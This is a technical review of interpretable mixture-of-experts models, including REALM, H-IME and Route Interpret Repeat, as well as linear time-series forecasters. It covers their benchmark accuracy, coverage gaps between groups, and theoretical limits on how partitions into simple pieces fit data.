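Suppose a student has four units, an input has the pattern $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, and $\omega$ is 2. The distance to a centre at $(0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1)$ is 0.1975, and the distance to a centre at $(0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3)$ is 0.35. The closer region gets 54 per cent of the weight when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9 per cent when $\beta = 50$. REALM starts with $\beta = 1$ and raises it during training, so that one expert eventually makes most of each prediction.

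These weights depend only on the pattern, so they are constant within a cell and don't create the extra slope term that soft routing usually does. In a regression, the weighted average of the experts' coefficients is therefore the model's slope inside the cell, although the prediction can jump at the cell's border. Each region is a union of whole cells and may be non-convex or have several separate parts.

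REALM then fits the linear experts with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, but this did little to shorten the formulas. In the largest region of each tabular dataset, the expert kept an average of 17.3 of 19 features for bicycle rentals, all 8 for Californian house prices and all 54 for forest cover.

If a region has too few training examples, REALM adds synthetic ones and takes their outcomes from the teacher. On the Californian data the minimum was 100 examples per region, but the 13,209 training examples were divided among 150 regions, an average of only 88 each. Many of the formulas therefore partly describe the teacher's predictions rather than recorded prices.

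Finally, REALM trains the explanatory gate, which plays no part in the main model's predictions.

In a test on artificial data with five known linear pieces, REALM's regions followed the true borders more closely than those of SEE-Net or the Mixture of Linear Models, which missed two of the five pieces almost entirely. The test used one sample of 2,000 points, and all three methods were given the correct number of regions.

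### Results on six datasets

The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results on the three tabular datasets, averaged over five runs. Bike Sharing (hourly rentals) and California Housing are scored by root mean squared error, so lower is better. Covertype (types of forest) is scored by AUC, so higher is better. LASSO is linear regression with a penalty that removes weak features, and XGBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees.

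| Model | Bike Sharing, error | California Housing, error | Covertype, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO or logistic regression | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| Additive model | 241.1 | 1.050 | 0.943 |
| Mixture of Linear Models, before merging | 875.5 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| Mixture of Linear Models, after merging | 823.2 | 0.682 | – |
| SEE-Net, interpretable version | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
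| Random forest | 94.5 | 0.536 | 0.956 |
| XGBoost | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Teacher network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |

REALM was the most accurate interpretable model on all three datasets, and it beat the random forest on Covertype. On the two regression tasks, it closed a little over half of the gap between LASSO and XGBoost. Nearly all of its remaining loss of accuracy occurred after distillation. On the rental data, the student's error was 90.4, close to the teacher's 89.5, but replacing the student's many cells with 50 regions raised the error to 142.3.

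REALM's lead is hard to interpret because the baselines are weak. An additive model's curves can be straight lines, so a well-tuned one should rarely do much worse than a linear model. The additive model tested here did much worse than LASSO on both regression tasks, which suggests it was poorly tuned.

LASSO's result on the rental data is also suspicious. Hourly rentals in this public dataset have a standard deviation of about 181, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 181, lower than LASSO's 203.5. REALM's error of 142.3 is better than that baseline, but by a smaller margin than over LASSO. The Mixture of Linear Models did far worse than predicting the average and varied greatly between runs, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it was unstable in their setup. They also left out the most relevant interpretable competitors, model trees and mixtures trained directly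 on the data.

The other three datasets contain images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and photographs of flowers (Flowers). REALM beat SEE-Net's interpretable version on all three and nearly matched the teacher on the digits. On the flowers, the student outperformed the teacher, and REALM kept part of that gain.

Some of the image regions are easy to recognise. Digits group by handwriting style, so slanted ones and thin upright ones fall into different regions. Dogs group largely by pose and framing, and trucks by the direction they face. The differences between the flower regions are less clear.

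The formulas are much harder to interpret than the regions. For images, the experts and the explanatory gate use features that the student learned, not pixels or named parts of an object. An expert for digits kept about 2,290 of 2,304 features, so a person could not read its formula even though it is linear. Cheng and colleagues therefore draw maps of the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. One map follows the outline of a car, and others highlight the background.

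### Which parts of REALM matter?

When Cheng and colleagues replaced the linear experts with constants, performance fell and varied more between runs on four of the six datasets.

After the explanatory gate took over the routing and the experts were refitted, the largest loss was 1.6 per cent, on Flowers, and the error fell slightly on Bike Sharing and California Housing. The California Housing result is surprising because the gate reproduced the original regions poorly there. A rather different partition worked just as well once the experts were refitted to it, which suggests that accuracy on this dataset depends more on having many local formulas than on the network's particular cells.

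Cheng and colleagues tried from 5 to 200 regions and found that the best number varied between datasets. On Covertype and California Housing, more regions always helped, though going from 150 to 200 made little difference on California Housing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell steadily as the number rose, and fell faster beyond 50. Their theoretical analysis also supports a moderate number, because each additional region leaves fewer examples for the others.

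On Bike Sharing, the error was lowest with 10 regions, at 134.7, compared with 142.3 for the 50 regions in the main results. The difference is within the variation between runs, but with 10 regions a reader would have 40 fewer formulas to check, with no apparent loss of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues chose 50 to match the settings of the competing methods.

### Explaining 150 regions

In the main version of REALM, the student's on-off pattern determines the region, and the explanatory gate only approximates that assignment after the fact. Even when the gate predicts the right region, its coefficients may suggest a reason that played no part in the assignment.

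The imitation was close on Bike Sharing, with an AUC of 0.988, and on Covertype. On California Housing, the gate's AUC of 0.738 means that, for an average region, an input from outside the region scores higher than a member about 26 per cent of the time. That error rate is more serious with 150 regions than with two, because almost every input lies outside any given region. In a sample of 13,209 inputs, a region with 88 members has over 13,000 inputs outside it, and about 3,400 of them would score higher than a typical member.

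The Californian gate looks simple because it used an average of only 1.4 of the 8 features to describe the largest region, but a short explanation has little value if it often gives the wrong region. A high AUC is not enough either, since a linear gate reproduced SEE-Net's regions perfectly on the same data, yet SEE-Net's predictions had more than six times REALM's error.

When the gate does the routing, as in the variant, the explanation of each assignment is exact. But the variant still averages the experts, and the weights now change continuously with the features. It therefore has the slope error of soft routing again, unless one expert has nearly all the weight.

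Even then, 150 regions are a lot to read. With eight features and a constant, the gate has 1,350 parameters and the experts have another 1,350. Fully explaining one assignment takes 149 comparisons.

With this change, the final model is an ordinary mixture of linear experts with a linear gate, and the neural network only guides its training. This fits Seo and Li's suggestion that better training could make simple models more accurate. To test that suggestion, someone would have to train the same mixture directly on the data, with the same number of regions, and compare the errors.

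## How much accuracy is lost, and can hard inputs be left to a black box?

Ismail and colleagues trained their mixtures directly on the data, whereas REALM derives its regions from a neural network. In work from 2022 and 2023, they tested the mixtures on shop sales, credit scores, medical records and time series. The interpretable version lost most of a neural network's advantage on some datasets and none of it on others. Much of that difference comes from the data and the models they compared it with.

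### Sales in a chain of shops

The Rossmann data record daily sales in 1,115 shops. The table gives root mean squared errors in predicted sales. Each mixture had 20 experts.

| Model | Gate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear regression | – | 1,499 |
| One additive network | – | 1,497 |
| One soft tree | – | 1,181 |
| Linear experts | linear | 1,299 |
| Soft-tree experts | linear | 821 |
| Linear experts | neural | 671 |
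| Soft-tree experts | neural | 548 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | – | 568 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | – | 491 |
| Neural network | – | 458 |

The fully readable mixture, with linear experts and a linear gate, closes only about a fifth of the gap between one linear regression and the neural network. A neural gate brings that to four fifths, and soft trees under a neural gate do slightly better than XGBoost. The neural gate and the soft trees both make the model harder to read. The single soft tree in the table had five levels, with 31 decision nodes that each had a weight for every one of the 30 features. Twenty trees of that size would have more than 18,000 weights.

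Adding experts raised accuracy up to about 40 linear experts or 20 soft trees. Beyond that, accuracy fell slightly because some experts were underused.

One of the 30 features is the number of customers in the shop on the day being predicted. A manager forecasting tomorrow's sales doesn't have that number, so these errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of real forecasts. The comparison between models is still fair, since they all had the same features. The customer count may also explain why several linear formulas do so much better than one. Sales are roughly the number of customers times the average amount each spends, and that average probably differs between types of shop, so each type needs its own coefficient on the number of customers.

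### Four smaller datasets

On four other tabular datasets, a mixture with a linear gate and two or three experts came close to the black boxes or beat them. The first three tasks are classification, scored by AUC (higher is better). The last is predicting a credit score, scored by error (lower is better). The explainable boosting machine is an additive model built from boosted trees.

| Model | Telecom customers leaving | Breast cancer | Card fraud | FICO score, error |
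|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.849 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 4.344 |
| Decision tree | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.956 | 4.900 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.852 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 3.512 |
| Mixture, linear gate | 0.860 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 3.370 |
| XGBoost | 0.828 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 3.345 |
| Neural network | 0.851 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 3.324 |

I would not read much into the three classification columns, and neither should anyone choosing a model.

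Logistic regression is within 0.011 of the mixture on all of these tasks, so there is almost no accuracy to lose. A fifth of the breast-cancer data is only about 114 cases, and a gap of 0.004 on so few could easily be due to chance. Ismail and colleagues also took the competing models' results from earlier publications, so the models may have been tested on different cases.

Only the FICO task shows a large gain over linear regression, and the experts there were two soft trees. The fraud result has a different weakness because its 28 features are principal components, or weighted blends of the original measurements. An expert's formula therefore doesn't describe a transaction in recognisable terms.

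### Forecasts that one linear model could make

The time-series results look like the strongest evidence for mixtures. Ismail and colleagues forecast electricity use, outdoor temperature and the oil temperature of electrical transformers 24, 48 and 168 steps ahead. A mixture of ten linear experts with a linear gate had a lower squared error than all four deep networks (two transformers, a recurrent network and a convolutional one) in 22 of 27 comparisons.

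But a single linear regression beat all four networks in 18 of the same 27, so most of the advantage comes from linear forecasting, not the mixture. The mixture improved on the single regression in 24 comparisons, with a median reduction in squared error of about 7 per cent. The gain was largest on one transformer series at the longest horizon, where the single regression's error was 0.109, the mixture's 0.071 and the best deep network's 0.140. When the temperature forecasts could use several weather variables, a deep network had the lowest error at every horizon.

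The mixture's gate also receives the experts' recent errors, which the deep networks did not receive. To check whether this was an unfair advantage, Ismail and colleagues gave past errors to the networks on another transformer series. At 168 steps, the recurrent network's error fell from 0.161 to 0.113, while the convolutional network's rose from 0.110 to 0.168. The mixture's error was 0.047. A single linear regression without past errors reached 0.049, so past errors cannot be the main reason linear models did better here. More likely, the deep networks of the time were a poor match for these series.

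The formulas are also far longer than the three-term example from the same work. The full electricity experts take 336 hourly values, or two weeks of history, as input. If every forecast hour has its own coefficients, a 24-hour forecast needs 8,064 coefficients per expert and 80,640 for all ten. A person can still inspect them as a plot. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) describes a plot of a linear forecaster's weights with evenly spaced stripes. The stripes appear because the model learned to rely on readings from a whole number of periods earlier.

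### Linear forecasters against the models of 2026

In 2023, DLinear, a one-layer linear model by Zeng and colleagues, matched or outperformed transformer forecasters on standard benchmarks, according to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026). Deep networks have improved since. On one dataset in *vLinear* (2026), DLinear had an average squared error of 0.403, against 0.387 for PatchTST, a transformer, and 0.369 for TimeMixer++, a deep network from 2025. DLinear's error was about 9 per cent higher than TimeMixer++'s, a modest difference.

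Those models train on the dataset they will forecast. Linear models have more trouble when one model has to cover many different series. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) attributes this to the need to first identify what kind of process produced the series, which can take more capacity than the forecast itself. In experiments with simple linear processes, separate linear models came close to the lowest possible error with only 300 observations each. A mixture of linear experts suits this problem because the gate can identify the kind of series and a linear formula can then make the forecast.

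*Super-Linear* (Nochumsohn, Marshanski and colleagues, 2025) applies such a mixture to time series that were not in the training data. Most of its experts specialise in one frequency, such as a daily cycle in hourly data. The gate measures how strong each frequency is in the recent history and blends the highest-scoring experts (twelve in the standard version). Training first fits the frequency experts separately, then freezes them and trains the gate.

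Super-Linear's average squared error on long-term benchmarks was 26 per cent lower than that of Chronos and 14 per cent lower than that of TimesFM, two pretrained models from 2024. Super-Linear has 2.5 million parameters, while the other two have about 200 million each. The gate's choices often make sense. For example, hourly electricity data mostly activate the expert for a 24-hour cycle. However, a blend of twelve experts has the same slope problem as all soft routing, so the choice of experts is easier to interpret than the forecast.

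Super-Linear is well behind current models. GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark for pretrained forecasters, divides each model's error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last season. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon (*$t_0$*, 2026). The naive forecast scores 1, and lower scores are better.

| Model | GIFT-Eval score |
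|---|---|
| Seasonal naive forecast | 1.000 |
| Super-Linear | 0.857 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 |
| TiRex-2, zero-shot | 0.697 |
| TiRex-2, pretrained | 0.678 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 |

The scores for the large models come from *Timestral* (2026). Super-Linear achieves a little over 40 per cent of TimesFM-3's improvement on the naive forecast, and its error is about 28 per cent higher than TimesFM-3's. Nochumsohn and colleagues concede that linear experts limit the model on highly nonlinear or chaotic series. Their training data mattered even more than the design. When trained on data that had not been resampled to create more frequencies, the model scored 1.603, far worse than the naive forecast.

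The large models' scores may be inflated by overlap between their training data and the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that about 94 per cent of 401 evaluation datasets had appeared in the training data of at least one of 22 such models. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap. TiRex-2's zero-shot entry, which should be less affected, scores 0.02 worse than its pretrained entry and 0.16 better than Super-Linear. The linear mixture is faster, taking 0.0018 seconds to forecast a batch of 64 series, against 0.074 for Chronos-2.

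### Sending some inputs to a black box

If simple experts are accurate on most inputs but poor on the rest, a designer can leave the rest to a black box. Ismail and colleagues' version, H-IME, has two gates. The first chooses between a trained black box and the group of simple experts, and the second chooses an expert from the group. A single gate would tend to pick the black box too often, because the black box is already trained.

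Training adds a penalty $\alpha U$, where $U$ is the average weight that the first gate gives to the black box. With hard choices, sending an input to the black box adds $\alpha$ to the loss for that input. The loss for a single expert is half its squared error, so if the simple expert is off by 3 and the black box by 1, the black box reduces this loss by $(9-1)/2 = 4$. Using it lowers the total only if $\alpha$ is below 4. A higher $\alpha$ therefore raises coverage, the share of inputs that the simple experts predict.

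| Simple experts | Gates | Coverage | Error on Rossmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neural network alone) | – | 0% | 458 |
| Linear | linear | 18% | 453 ± 38 |
| Linear | neural | 32% | 507 ± 12 |
| Soft trees | linear | 40% | 487 ± 18 |
| Soft trees | neural | 43% | 452 ± 14 |

Soft trees could handle about 40 per cent of the cases with little or no loss of accuracy, but linear formulas only about half as many before the error rose. The best result needed neural gates, which a reader cannot inspect.

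On the FICO data, H-IME sent only 0.2 per cent of cases to the black box and had an error of 3.290, better than both the mixture alone (3.370) and the neural network alone (3.324). The black box is very unlikely to explain this. To produce the whole improvement, it would have had to remove errors of about 16 points on each of those cases, five times the typical error. Differences between training runs, or better experts, are more likely causes.

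A designer can also set a minimum coverage directly. In *AALF*, Jakobs and Liebig (2024) use a linear forecaster by default and a deep network only at selected time steps. Let $\ell(t)$ be the linear model's squared error at time $t$ minus the deep network's. They prove that the best selection uses the linear model wherever $\ell(t)$ is zero or negative and, if that is too few steps, adds the steps with the smallest positive values until it reaches the minimum. Suppose five steps have differences of −3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 6. Without a minimum, the linear model handles the first two steps. With a minimum of four, it also handles the next two, which adds 2.5 to the total squared error, and the deep network handles only the last step, where its squared error is lower by 6.

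This rule requires the true outcomes, so in practice a classifier is trained on past data to approximate it. Because the classifier takes both models' forecasts as input, the deep network has to run at every step and can influence the choice of model even when the linear model makes the forecast.

The deep network's accuracy advantage depends on the data. Across six collections of time series, the best deep network's error was 27 per cent lower than the linear model's on Australian electricity demand but only 1 per cent lower on weather, and the linear model was more accurate on one collection. Jakobs and Liebig conclude that choosing the linear model almost every time gives competitive forecasts.

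### Route, Interpret, Repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start with a trained black box and replace it bit by bit. They work mainly with images, where a formula over pixels would mean nothing, so they first translate the black box's internal features into concepts, such as grey legs or a solid belly pattern. Their method, Route, Interpret, Repeat, then goes through these steps:

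1. A selector, which is a neural network, reads the concepts and decides which images a new expert should handle.
2. The expert learns to match the black box on those images, using logical rules that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not".
3. A new black box, called the residual, learns the difference between the old black box and the expert, with most weight on the images that no expert has taken.
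4. The process repeats on the residual.

The selector and expert train together to minimise the average loss on the images they take. On its own, this objective would let the selector take a few easy images and ignore the rest. Ghosh and colleagues therefore set a minimum coverage $\tau$ for each round and add the penalty

$$\lambda \max(0,\, \tau - \zeta)^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is the selector's average probability of taking an image. For chest X-rays, the targets for three successive experts were 60, 20 and 15 per cent. The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90 per cent of cases or when the residual's accuracy falls below 70 per cent.

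Different experts can use different concepts to reach the same answer. To recognise a bay-breasted warbler, one expert used the solid belly, another the multicoloured back and a third the grey legs. Some rules are long. Recognising a rhinoceros auklet took about 80 concepts on average with one black box and 6 with another.

The table gives accuracy for birds and animals and AUC for the medical images. ResNet and ViT are two types of image network.

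| Dataset | Black box, all images | Experts, covered images | Coverage | Experts and residual, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds (ViT) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals (ResNet) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Animals (ViT) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
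| Fluid on chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

Adding the residual lowers the score every time, because it handles the hardest images. Judging from the figures, it gets only about two thirds of its images right for birds with the ResNet. The original black box also does badly on these images, so leaving them to a black box does not solve the problem. On the Rossmann data, by contrast, the neural network was much better than a simple model on the cases that went to it. A black box is therefore worth using when only the simple experts do badly on an input, but if every model does badly, it may be better to leave the input to a person.

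A competing method, which adds a black-box correction to every prediction of a single concept model, matched or slightly beat the experts with their residual on all seven tasks. But Ghosh and colleagues use a black box for only 2 to 10 per cent of images.

Readable rules can also expose a shortcut that a network has learned. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which water birds usually appeared on water and land birds on land. It recognised 96 per cent of water birds on water but only 67 per cent of those on land. The experts' rules showed that the network was relying on the background, since the rule for a water bird it had mistaken for a land bird included the concept "forest". They then retrained the network with extra layers that remove information about the background, and extracted new experts from it. The new rules contained no background concepts, and accuracy on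 water birds was about 90 per cent on both backgrounds.

The repair changed the network rather than the rules, and it needed labels for the backgrounds. The researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew what to look for. Finding an unknown shortcut would require a concept for it.

### Accuracy on covered inputs

The experts' 0.86 on birds and the black box's 0.88 look close, but they describe different images. The experts' figure leaves out the hardest tenth. If the black box also gets about two thirds of that tenth right, its accuracy on the other nine tenths is

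$$\frac{0.88 - 0.1 \times 0.66}{0.9} \approx 0.90.$$

The fair comparison is then 0.86 against 0.90, a loss of four points, which is twice as large as it first seemed. The loss is the same over all images (0.84 against 0.88).

Ismail and colleagues report errors on the same inputs for one H-IME model with soft trees.

| Model | Cases sent to soft trees | Cases sent to the black box |
|---|---|---|
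| Neural network alone | 121 | 570 |
| One soft tree alone | 92 | 1,292 |
| H-IME | 24 | 519 |

The neural network's error is almost five times higher on the cases the trees don't cover than on those they do, so its average error over all cases would be a misleading standard for the covered ones. Even a single soft tree beats the network on the covered cases. Some of these cases may be trivial, since the data include days when a shop is closed and sells nothing. If closed days make up much of the covered group, the 43 per cent coverage overstates how often the trees can predict sales when shops are open.

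In the other column, which covers the cases H-IME sends to its black box, H-IME's error is 519 and the neural network's is 570. The two networks were evidently not identical, so part of H-IME's advantage may come from a better black box.

### Who gets no explanation

Coverage can also differ widely between groups of people, even when it is 90 per cent overall. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that predicts reoffending with three rules and sends everyone else to a random forest. The rules cover people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, and people aged 30 or over with one to three. No rule covers defendants under 24, whatever their record.

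They measure such gaps by subtracting the coverage of the least covered group from that of the most covered. They trained thousands of models with four methods on data about reoffending, income and employment, and kept those nearly as accurate as a reference model. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, meaning that simple rules handled almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than defendants in other racial groups.

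The gaps were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25 and 75 per cent, partly for arithmetical reasons. If 95 per cent of people are covered, a group that makes up half of them must have at least 90 per cent coverage, though a group that makes up only 5 per cent could have none.

Individual assignments can be arbitrary too. Let $p$ be the share of the nearly equally accurate models that cover a given person. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure arbitrariness as $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly. Arbitrariness was also highest at intermediate coverage.

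To reduce the group gaps, Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a coverage gap above 5 percentage points in the training data. The gaps on new data shrank considerably, accuracy hardly changed, and the models needed few or no extra rules. The limit did not make individual assignments less arbitrary, so two equally accurate models could still differ in whether they used a rule or a random forest for a particular defendant.

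## When does a partition into simple pieces fail to fit the data?

Before leaving hard inputs to a black box, a designer needs to know why the simple experts fail on them. The invented city suits a mixture perfectly because the price on each bank follows a straight line, a flat border separates the banks, and the data include each house's location. In real data, the relationship within a group may be curved, one group may surround another, or the feature that separates the groups may be missing.

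### What the theorems guarantee

*A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models* (2016) showed that, with enough experts, a mixture with a linear gate and soft routing can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs arbitrarily closely, even if every expert is a constant. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* that the same holds for hard routing. If the regions are small enough, the function hardly changes within any of them, so one constant per region is enough.

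These results do not limit the number of experts. *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling* (2017) points out that the theorem for linear experts does not give the rate at which the error falls as experts are added. Another theorem gives a rate, but only for a narrower class of functions.

He and colleagues calculate a rate for constant experts with hard routing. Let there be $d$ features, each between 0 and 1, and let the function change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. With $K$ experts, the best mixture has a maximum error of at most

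$$\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\,\lfloor K^{1/d} \rfloor},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With one feature, ten experts reduce this bound to a tenth of its value for a single constant. With ten features, it takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ experts just to halve it. The bound covers the worst case, and linear experts do better than constants on smooth functions, but the number of features matters for them too.

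### The cost of a curve

Suppose the outcome is $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and $K$ linear experts each handle a piece of width $h = 1/K$. On each piece, the straight line through the curve's two end points is too high by $h^2/4$ in the middle. Lowering the line by half that amount makes it too low by $h^2/8$ at the ends and too high by $h^2/8$ in the middle. No other line has a smaller maximum error, so the best possible result is

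$$\text{maximum error} = \frac{1}{8K^2}.$$

The maximum error on the curve is 0.125 with one expert and 0.031 with two, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires only two experts.

A grid needs many more cells if the outcome is the sum of ten squared features. Within a cell, the errors for the ten features all peak together at the corners, so $K$ pieces per feature give a maximum error of $10/(8K^2)$. Three pieces per feature give an error of 0.139, so meeting the same tolerance of 0.1 takes four. The grid then has $4^{10}$ cells, or about a million, each with its own formula. An additive model would fit the data exactly with ten curves, one per feature, which a reader could see on a single page.

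Regions of other shapes reduce the number, but not enough. With a linear gate and hard routing, a linear formula can stay within 0.1 of this outcome only if its region fits inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Such a ball has less than a thousandth of the volume of the ten-dimensional cube of inputs, so even a perfectly trained mixture would need more than 1,200 experts.

A low average error is much easier to achieve than a low worst-case error. If the ten features are independent and evenly distributed, a single linear formula explains 94 per cent of the variance in the outcome, although it is off by 1.67 at the corners of the cube. A small mixture may therefore be adequate for typical cases but poor for unusual ones.

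Californian house prices seem to be a real example of this problem. REALM's error kept falling as Cheng and colleagues added linear experts, and was 0.608 with 150. In *Neural Additive Experts*, the explainable boosting machine, which has one curve for each of the eight features and no partition, had an error of 0.559. The two tests used different splits of the data, but XGBoost did about equally well in both (0.461 and 0.443), so the comparison is reasonable. Eight curves probably describe these prices better than 150 linear formulas. The steady fall in REALM's error also suggests curvature, because if the data were made up of a few linear groups, the error would stop falling once each group had an expert.

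### Regions that surround other regions

Now suppose that one price formula holds in the centre of a city and another in the suburbs all around it. Two experts should be enough, but a linear gate cannot assign them correctly. Expert $k$ handles an input $x$ if its score is at least as high as every other expert's:

$$(v_k - v_j)^\top x \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

If this is true at two points $a$ and $b$, it is also true at every point $ta + (1-t)b$ on the straight line between them, because the left-hand side there is a weighted average of its values at $a$ and $b$. The region is therefore convex. A line from one suburb to the suburb opposite runs through the centre, so a single expert that covers both suburbs must also cover the centre.

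The gate has to divide the suburbs among at least three experts, and with three the centre becomes a triangle. With eight it becomes an octagon, which still has an area about 5 per cent larger than the circular centre it surrounds. Each of the eight experts has to learn the same formula from an eighth of the suburban sales, so the reader sees eight formulas that differ only because of noise. A decision tree that splits on one feature at a time has a similar problem, since its leaves are boxes and it takes at least four of them to surround a fifth.

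He and colleagues analyse a disc inside a ring, where one expert is right for the disc and another for the ring. A linear gate's error in assigning inputs stays above a fixed level, even if inputs close to the border are ignored. Adding experts with other formulas does not help. A quadratic gate, whose scores include squares and products of the features, can represent the circular border, and its error shrinks towards zero as its coefficients grow. However, with ten features, each of its scores has 66 terms, compared with 11 for the linear gate.

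He and colleagues also propose a more flexible gate that stores a set of expert weights at every point of a grid and interpolates between them. It can approximate regions of almost any shape, but with ten features and a spacing of 0.1 the grid would have about 26 billion points. In the city example, adding the distance from the centre as a feature would be much simpler. A linear gate or a tree could then separate the two groups with one threshold, but an analyst has to know which distance matters.

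Cheng and colleagues' artificial data also had a square centre with a ring around it, but did not test this weakness because the ring had a different formula on each of its four sides. All five regions were therefore convex, and a linear gate could have separated them exactly.

### When a neural gate hides the complexity

A neural gate can form regions that are shaped like rings or islands, or that consist of several separate parts. This probably explains some of its large advantage over a linear gate on the Rossmann sales data. Ismail and colleagues take that advantage as a sign that some problems need a high-capacity gate. But the same flexibility lets the gate determine the prediction in place of the local models.

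If the outcome is the sum of ten squares and lies between 0 and 10, a neural gate could compute it and sort the inputs into 50 bands of width 0.2. An expert that always predicts the middle of its band would never be off by more than 0.1, so fifty constants would replace more than 1,200 linear formulas. Each expert would be as simple as possible, but the explanation for a prediction of 4.1 would be that the gate chose the expert that always predicts 4.1. All the complexity would be in the gate's weights, where the reader cannot see it.

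Cheng and colleagues' check of replacing every expert with a constant would expose this example, because the experts are already constants and nothing would change. The example also shows why the number of experts is a poor way to compare the simplicity of mixtures with different kinds of gate, since ten experts with a neural gate may form a more complicated model than a hundred with a linear gate.

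### What more experts cost

Adding experts is the obvious remedy for curves and awkward borders, but it leaves less data for each expert and makes the gate harder to learn. In He and colleagues' bound on the squared error of a soft mixture, the cost of learning the gate from $n$ examples is proportional to

$$\frac{Kd}{n}\log(Kdn).$$

With ten features and 10,000 examples, going from 10 experts to 100 multiplies this term by almost twelve. The bound has another term for the errors in the experts' own formulas, and that term also grows with the number of experts.

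Cheng and colleagues use a rule of thumb to judge whether there are enough data to fit linear experts that use all $p$ features. With $n$ examples and $K$ regions, $n/(Kp\log p)$ should be well above 1. On the Californian data, the value was still about 5 with 150 regions, and accuracy was still improving. On the bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with 10 regions, where the value was 20, and rose as more regions were added. On handwritten digits, the value was only 0.54 with five regions, yet the predictions were almost perfect. The rule is therefore useful as a warning that data may be scarce, but not for choosing the number of experts. The value is also an average across regions, so the smallest regions may have far fewer examples than it suggests.

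More regions also put more inputs close to a border. With a single feature and one border in the middle of its range, 2 per cent of evenly distributed inputs lie within 0.01 of the border. In the grid with four pieces for each of ten features, 46 per cent lie within 0.01 of some border, so a small measurement error could change which formula applies to almost half of the inputs. Cheng and colleagues also derive a guarantee for linear gates with noisy inputs. The guarantee is informative only if the winning expert's lead exceeds a threshold that grows slowly with the number of regions. The threshold is 1.9 times as high for 150 regions as for five, if the noise and the limit on the gate's coefficients stay the same.

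Switching formulas at a border does little harm if the two formulas nearly agree there, but in the first city they don't. Suppose training puts the border slightly too far west, so that 1 per cent of houses lie between the learned border and the river. The model prices these houses with the wrong formula and is off by 100 thousand euros on average. The mean error over the whole city is only 1 thousand euros, which looks excellent. He et al. prove more generally that two hard gates with almost identical borders can differ by the full size of a jump at some inputs, even though their average squared difference is small if few inputs lie between the borders. A test of average accuracy can therefore miss large errors for people near a border.

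Soft routing removes the jumps, but at the price of exact slopes.

### Inputs outside the training range

Extra experts help even less with inputs beyond the training data. A linear gate does not bound the outermost regions, so their formulas apply however far an input is from the data. The sales in the city cover houses up to 100 years old, but for a 250-year-old house on the east bank, the formula still gives a price, which is minus 100 thousand euros.

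A finer partition does not fix predictions outside the range of the training data. For the curve $x^2$, a mixture trained between 0 and 1 predicts 2.47 at $x = 2$ with two experts and 2.90 with ten, while the correct value is 4. With any number of experts the prediction stays below 3, because the last expert can only continue the curve's slope at the edge of the data.

The gate also does not flag inputs far from the training data. As an input moves away from a border, the softmax weight of the winning expert approaches 1. A house 50 kilometres west of the river would get a weight of almost exactly 1 for the west-bank expert, even if the data included no sales within 40 kilometres of it, because a high weight means only that the other experts have lower scores. A simple safeguard is to store the range of each feature in each region and flag any input outside those ranges, though this would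 miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

### Experts that can bend

If the relationship within a region is curved, a designer can use curved experts instead of adding more straight ones. Chatterjee and colleagues make this argument for classification. When every expert is a tree, the tree has to grow to fit a region with a smooth or elliptical boundary, even though another type of model could describe that region directly. But their own quadratic experts become unreadable with many features because they contain so many products between features.

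Additive experts avoid those products. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, who introduced *Neural Additive Experts* in 2026, give each feature its own small set of experts. Each expert turns the value of its feature into a contribution to the prediction, so a user can plot it as a curve. A gate then weights the experts separately for each feature, and the model adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \omega_0 + \sum_{i} \sum_{k} r_{ik}(x)\, o_{ik}(x_i).$$

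Here $\omega_0$ is a constant, $o_{ik}$ is the curve of expert $k$ for feature $i$, and $r_{ik}$ is its weight. Each curve depends on one feature, but the weights can depend on all the features.

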